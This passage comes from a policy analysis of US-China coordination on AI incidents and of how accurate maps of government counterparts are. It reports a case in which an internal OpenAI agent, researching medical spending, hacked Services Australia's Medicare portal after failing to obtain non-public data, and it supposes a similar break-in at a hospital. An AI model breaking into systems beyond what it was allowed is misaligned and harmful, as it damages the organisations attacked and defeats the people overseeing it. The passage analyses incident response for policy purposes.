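Hours 6 to 20 are probably the most dangerous. Chinese investigators know that the attack came through American servers but not who ordered it. China has publicly accused the NSA of hacking its national time service, so they would have reason to suspect the NSA again. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns that the two countries have no shared criteria for when to give notice and no common understanding of how to respond. One side could therefore mistake a technical failure for an attack.

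At hour 10, Chinese officials would have to choose which office should contact the United States. The police have working contacts with American law enforcement, the foreign ministry can summon the American ambassador, and He Lifeng's office can call Bessent's. The AI incident channel should settle this choice in advance, but by mid-November the two governments had not publicly named anyone to staff it. If Chinese officials called the Treasury, it would have no logs from the attack and no power to search the company's computers.

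Bessent's plan for each government to warn about its own country's models would not help here, because Washington would learn of the break-in from Beijing. The channel would be more useful if the victim's government could also use it to ask whether a model from the other country was responsible.

The company's legal duties would not speed up coordination much. California gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A break-in that hurt nobody might not count as a critical safety incident, and a report to the state would not automatically reach the Chinese government.

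If a Chinese company's AI agent broke into an American hospital's computer network, the FBI and CISA would probably start the investigation. Bessent could call He Lifeng, who has no known formal authority over the CAC or the police and would have to ask them for help. The company might already know what had happened, but it would be unlikely to tell Americans without permission from Chinese officials.

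### What happened in Australia

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent, which was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, to research medical spending. Early on June 19, Australian time, the agent failed to get non-public data from one health agency. It then hacked Services Australia's Medicare statistics portal and retrieved both public and non-public data.

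OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It emailed Services Australia at 2:42 a.m. on September 10, 83 days after the breach. The email went to an address meant for security tips from the public, and staff did not see it until a daily check almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on September 15. The news did not reach the Prime Minister's office, the national cyber coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute until nine days after the email arrived.

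Officials took longer still to understand the breach. Government Services Minister Katy Gallagher said officials were not confident they knew what the agent had been doing until OpenAI gave a technical briefing on September 22, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the way OpenAI had notified the government was unacceptable. He also dated the breach to July 18, a month later than the tabled documents do.

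Australia and the United States are close allies, so this case is a useful check on how much of a delay comes from mistrust. OpenAI offered a briefing in its first email, and Australia did not have to wonder whether American intelligence was behind the break-in. The Prime Minister's office still heard about it three months late.

OpenAI was responsible for most of that delay. Governments can only use a hotline to share what they know, so even one staffed all night might not have shortened the first 83 days. The other nine days had more to do with mandates. OpenAI described a "security vulnerability" in its email, and Services Australia's cybersecurity team seems to have handled it as an ordinary software flaw. That was a reasonable reading of the team's job, but it meant that the people responsible for AI safety heard about it much later.

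The government then ordered a review by six bodies, including the signals intelligence agency and the AI Safety Institute. *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, published by the Prime Minister's department, has separate chapters on companies' reporting duties, escalation and information sharing between agencies. The third of its 18 recommendations is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The government accepted all 18 and plans a dedicated regulator with "significant penalties".

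A deadline for companies would probably help Washington and Beijing more than a faster telephone line. Each government could set a deadline for its own companies without the other's agreement, though in the United States a binding national rule would require an act of Congress.

### When overlap helps

Overlap also gives governments another channel when one closes. After China suspended its arms control talks with the State Department in July 2024, the White House and the Chinese foreign minister kept talking, and the leaders agreed on their nuclear statement that November. If only the State Department had been authorized to discuss arms control, the statement might have been delayed.

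The September 2026 summit added more channels of this kind, and some experts thought the resulting working groups could keep problems from escalating (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). In November, officers met in Shanghai as planned, two days after the United States announced its new chip rule.

Overlapping mandates can help the two countries keep talking when an official leaves or a ministry is weak, but they are of little use when a leader decides to close several channels at once, as China did with its military and climate talks in August 2022.

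### Bureaucracy or rivalry?

Decisions like that one support the rival view that the talks achieve little because the two governments distrust each other and want to win. Asia Society accepts that mistrust is fundamental but thinks bureaucracy "may be the more immediate constraint". Xiao, deputy director of Tsinghua University's security centre, disagrees. Experts already discuss many of these issues in unofficial talks, so Xiao considers the main obstacles "less technical than political".

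Xiao gives examples from the summer of 2026. Bessent suggested sanctions on Chinese AI companies after Moonshot released Kimi K3, amid claims that Chinese firms had copied abilities from American models. A Chinese government database then reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba banned its staff from using the model. Xiao asks both governments to avoid new restrictions just before a dialogue. Most of Xiao's suggested remedies would require more of Washington than of Beijing, though Xiao also criticises China for not publishing a clear agenda.

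The events of November fit Xiao's account. The American chip rule took effect on the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that at the summit Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for coordination on safety. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump had said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Even if the government were better organised, it would still have to follow a president who did not want new limits.

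Cooperation on fentanyl also suggests that coordination depends mainly on political will. Biden raised the drug trade with Xi in 2023, and the leaders' agreement led to police cooperation and intelligence sharing that had begun to produce results by 2024, according to Project Syndicate. The agencies' mandates overlapped both before and after the agreement.

Bureaucracy explains other failures better than mistrust of China does. The Commerce Department reportedly took six months to carry out curbs that Trump had approved on the cloud company Megaspeed. Mistrust was a reason to act sooner, so it cannot explain that delay. Both leaders supported the military crisis memorandum in September, but disagreements within the American administration reportedly held it up.

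The evidence so far suggests that rivalry has more influence on whether officials meet, and bureaucracy on what happens after their leaders agree. Some future evidence could separate the two more clearly:

- **Named contacts.** Suppose both governments name technical staff for the incident channel while relations stay as they are. If warnings then become faster and more detailed, the lack of clear responsibility was a large part of the problem.
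- **Similar incidents with allies.** If Washington warned Canberra within a day but took weeks to warn Beijing about the same kind of break-in, mistrust would be the likelier cause. Similar delays in both cases would point to the agencies or the companies.
- **New sanctions.** If well-staffed technical talks stop after each new restriction and resume when relations improve, better organisation is not enough.

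The two governments could use an unannounced drill to find out sooner why coordination fails. If nobody answered a channel that had staff on duty, the likely reason would be an order from above or fear of acting without one. If someone answered but could not find out which company ran the AI agent involved, the problem would be the agencies' powers and their links with industry. The drill would also have to take place during a dispute, because officials' response when relations are good would be little evidence of how they would respond when relations are strained.

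## Do maps of counterparts help dialogue, and how accurate have they been?

Maps of counterparts are supposed to help officials with questions such as whom to contact, which they would have to know before they could run a drill on the incident channel. There seems to be no study comparing talks that used a map with talks that did not, so the evidence that maps help is indirect. Their accuracy is easier to judge, because two of them named bodies or people whose roles later became public.

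### What a map could do for officials

A map of counterparts might help each government pick delegates who can talk to each other. MacCarthy and Schonander base this argument on the 2024 Geneva meeting. They say American technical experts faced Chinese political and foreign policy officials, and the conversation drifted to politics and trade. However, Asia Society calls the same Americans generalists, and MacCarthy and Schonander leave out the Chinese regulators and technology ministries that attended. The idea is sensible, but one meeting is weak evidence for it, especially when the idea's supporters explain that meeting in opposite ways.

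A map can also show who would have to approve a promise. China's 2010 promise on government purchasing and the American chip curbs of 2026 both show the need for this. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent already knew that the chip curbs depended on the Commerce Department, so a map would probably help more with the Chinese system. An American negotiator may not know, for example, that He Lifeng has no known formal authority over the CAC.

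The best evidence that maps of counterparts are accurate comes from their identification of missing equivalents, since anyone can check a gap against laws and official announcements. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes how Chinese experts became keener on an institute of their own after Britain and the United States founded theirs in late 2023. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed for the role, and CnAISDA appeared about 15 months after the British and American institutes. Even with this counterpart in place, Asia Society still found no serious American engagement with China's AI safety community in June 2026.

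The least supported claim about these maps is that they show whom to call in a crisis. CnAISDA lists a phone number and address at Tsinghua University, which has no power to make a company shut down a model. In mid-November, EconoTimes found no public information on staffing for the AI incident channel, so a map could not name anyone to call there. In the 2023 balloon crisis, the Pentagon knew whom to call, but this did not help.

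### The IAPS list and CnAISDA's members

In October 2024, four months before China presented CnAISDA, IAPS published a study of Chinese bodies that did similar work to the British and American AI safety institutes. Elmgren and Guest (2024), in *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, recommended five of them as the most promising for foreign institutes to approach. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) lists the eight members that CnAISDA named on its website:

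| CnAISDA member | Among the five recommended in 2024? |
|---|---|
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Yes |
| CAICT | Yes |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Yes |
| Tsinghua University | Yes, through its Institute for AI International Governance |
| CCID | No |
| Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences | No |
| Peking University | No |
| Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | No |

Four of the five recommended bodies joined; the exception was TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee. But the study did not recommend the other four of the eight members, or include them in its longer list of possible counterparts.

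That is a good result for a study that was not trying to predict the membership. The test was not very hard, though, because CAICT, the Beijing Academy and the Shanghai AI Laboratory already ran platforms for evaluating models. TC260 was also a sound recommendation, since it went on to publish the second AI Safety Governance Framework, but as a standards committee it may never have been a candidate for an association made up mostly of research institutions.

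The method largely explains the misses. Elmgren and Guest left out academic groups unless they had unusually close ties to policymakers, which may explain why Peking University is absent. They also searched for safety work, and CCID had little connection to AI of any kind. Singer and colleagues call CCID the most surprising member and suggest it may be there to represent industrial development.

Elmgren and Guest also considered a safety network that the scientist Zeng Yi had announced, but doubted its importance, partly because its website was only in English. When CnAISDA launched, its website was also only in English. Zeng is a professor at the Institute of Automation, one of the members the study missed.

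### Sheehan's two expectations

Sheehan correctly predicted who would lead the Chinese delegation. He Lifeng led the Chinese side opposite Bessent on September 20, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a Xinhua story, reports that they discussed AI as well as trade. The prediction was fairly easy because the two men had led the trade talks since 2025, but it was more accurate than a rumour MacCarthy and Schonander passed on in July that China might send Cai Qi.

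The public record does not support Sheehan's other expectation. Sheehan thought the NDRC was a logical choice to lead the delegation and that the job would otherwise probably go to the foreign ministry's arms control department. Neither body appears in the Chinese accounts of the New York session. The Ministry of Commerce announced the session, but Sheehan had mentioned that ministry only in connection with export controls. Asia Society came closer by naming the commerce and foreign ministries as bodies that could take part in talks but could not bring other agencies into line.

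China has not published a list of delegates, so an NDRC official may still have led the working-level team. Sheehan's second expectation is therefore unconfirmed rather than clearly wrong.

Apart from Bessent, the only American the Xinhua story names is the trade representative, Jamieson Greer. Asia Society's summary of the American bodies involved omits his office. Both maps focused on officials who worked on AI and gave less weight to those already taking part in trade talks.

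### How analysts build a map

Elmgren and Guest read selected English-language work on AI governance in China, then searched Google and the Chinese engine Sogou for "AI safety" in Chinese, together with words for testing, standards or international cooperation. Finally, they searched Chinese government websites for the same terms. They included a body if it did at least one of the main jobs of a safety institute and was part of the government or closely linked to it. Other researchers could easily repeat this search, but it finds only bodies that leave a public trace, so it would miss most of what the Ministry of State Security does.

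Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, mapped positions instead of agencies. They read 44 American and Chinese policy and company documents line by line and graded how far the two countries agreed on each risk and each method of governing AI. They found strong or moderate overlap on subjects such as system reliability and algorithmic transparency. But they collected the documents in April 2024, and by the time the paper came out in May 2025, Trump had revoked the Biden order that supplied an important part of the American material.

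Interviews can reveal information that isn't in documents. Singer and colleagues combined dozens of interviews with a survey of hundreds of Chinese media and Party documents, and suggested that the NDRC might be the department behind CnAISDA. A year later Sheehan reported hearing the same, but he had commented on a draft of their paper, so his report is weaker confirmation than a fully independent one would be. Sheehan also tracks the NDRC's rise through the signatures on regulations, which are a firmer check because the agencies themselves publish them.

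### What unofficial dialogues add

Analysts also learn about the other country's system by meeting people who work in it or advise it. These are some of the better-documented dialogues that cover AI:

| Dialogue | Type | Meetings | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings and Tsinghua | Track 2 | At least 13 between October 2019 and November 2025 | A glossary of AI terms |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Track 2 | Five sessions since October 2023 | Joint statements by scientists |
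| China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue, with the Asia Society | Track 1.5 | Third meeting in August 2026 | Proposals on politics, trade, technology and culture |
| Digital economy dialogue | Track 2 | Eight by October 2025 | A consensus agreement |

Two private foundations have funded the Brookings dialogue, which meets in neutral countries. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, which former Pentagon official Colin Kahl co-wrote in April 2024, explains how the glossary began. At the ninth round, in Munich that February, the two teams discussed six terms, including "lethality" and "autonomous weapons systems". They compared the definitions that each government's agencies had already published, so that officials could see where the two differed, but did not try to agree on a shared definition. The glossary came out in August 2024, and the two institutions updated it in January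 2026.

According to Brookings, the participants have cleared up some myths about how each country uses AI in national security and agreed that people must keep control of the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi affirmed much the same principle on nuclear weapons seven months after Brookings published this. The dialogue may have helped bring that about, but the United States had held a similar policy since 2022. The organisers are also not neutral judges of their own work.

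A more recent case hints at influence. Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that more than 30 people met in Dubai that November and discussed tiers of AI risk and the meaning of "loss of control". Almost a year later, the Chinese outlet Yuyuan Tantian suggested both subjects for the official talks. But China's safety framework had already introduced risk grades, so the idea of risk tiers could have come from there.

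The China Focus essay suggests that little of this work reaches policymakers. In the United States, the people who attend unofficial dialogues and the people who brief Congress are mostly separate groups, and nobody has the job of passing the glossary's definitions to NIST. The essay proposes named liaisons between the dialogues and the standards bodies, NIST and TC260.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are mainly for scientists. At the Beijing session in March 2024, participants named five "red lines" that AI should not cross, such as copying itself autonomously. Andrew Yao, one of the main conveners, and Xue Lan, who signed two of the dialogues' statements, later helped build CnAISDA. A map based on these people might have been better than one based on institutions at predicting who would speak for the association.

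There was a clue even in CCID's case, since it had taken part in unofficial talks on the digital economy. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) came out of one series of such talks, in which former officials and experts discuss subjects such as semiconductors.

The Track 1.5 dialogue is the closest of these to government. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) reports that Chinese agencies, local authorities and think tanks met Americans, including the Asia Society, in Beijing on August 25, less than four weeks before the official session in New York. They were due to discuss AI, but the announcement gives no results. Meetings like this give the Asia Society some access to the system it maps, but also a reason to view dialogue favorably.

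### Objections to maps

Maps go out of date quickly, at least on the American side. Asia Society's June 2026 briefing lists Chris Fall as head of CAISI, but he resigned in July. Asia Society also hoped for a new White House AI adviser who could work across industry and government, but in October Trump gave the coordinating role to the head of American intelligence. The Chinese half has stayed more accurate, since Zhuang Rongwen still runs the CAC and He Lifeng still leads the economic talks. Officials can allow for these changes if every entry has a date and they rely more on an agency's legal powers than on its director's name.

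Outsiders also cannot see informal power well. No organisation chart would have shown that David Sacks could apparently help to stop an executive order with a phone call after leaving the White House. Analysts can label their guesses, as Sheehan usually does, which tells readers which parts of a map are uncertain but doesn't supply the missing information.

Each government chooses its own delegates, but a map of counterparts can help the other side respond. Sheehan suggests, for instance, that the CAC could lead a working group on testing even though it is unlikely to lead the whole delegation. The way a host invites China may also affect whom China sends. China sent a vice minister of science to the 2023 AI summit in Britain after what its leaders saw as a last-minute invitation. It sent Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing to the 2025 summit in Paris after an early invitation at leader level. Sheehan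 thinks the Paris summit's broader emphasis may also have influenced that choice.

Leaders can override any map of counterparts, as China's leadership did when it closed several channels in August 2022. This is a serious objection to such maps if the talks aim at a bargain between governments. Sheehan, MacCarthy and Schonander all favour more modest talks, in which each country acts for its own reasons and the two compare their methods. Such talks depend more on finding the right technical people, so a map would be more useful, although leaders would still decide whether those people could meet.

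### What Chinese analysts look at

Sheehan imagined that someone in China was writing the same kind of piece about Washington. The Chinese analyses available in English tend to start from topics and leaders instead of agencies. In January 2024, Tsinghua researchers Wang Yifan and Zhu Rongsheng published an essay, later published in translation by CSIS as *What Topics Can Be Discussed in the China-U.S. Artificial Intelligence Dialogue*. They sorted possible topics by how likely the two governments were to agree, and saw more room for agreement on crime, terrorism and ways to identify AI-generated video than on military uses. They also listed the misuse of export controls as a topic for cooperation, while MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep export controls out of the talks.

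Wang and Zhu noted that the United States had cut a passage on human control of nuclear launches from its declaration on military AI. They thought the subject was too sensitive, and compliance too hard to verify, for the major powers to agree on arms control soon. Ten months later Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control nuclear launches, though without any means of verification. A map of agencies would probably not have predicted this agreement either.

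Fudan University also focuses on leaders, linking the failure to hold a second round of AI talks to Trump's return to office. An analysis based on leaders and subjects does not go out of date whenever an official resigns, but it can make Washington look more united than it is. A Chinese negotiator who relied on it might treat what Bessent says about chips as the final US position.
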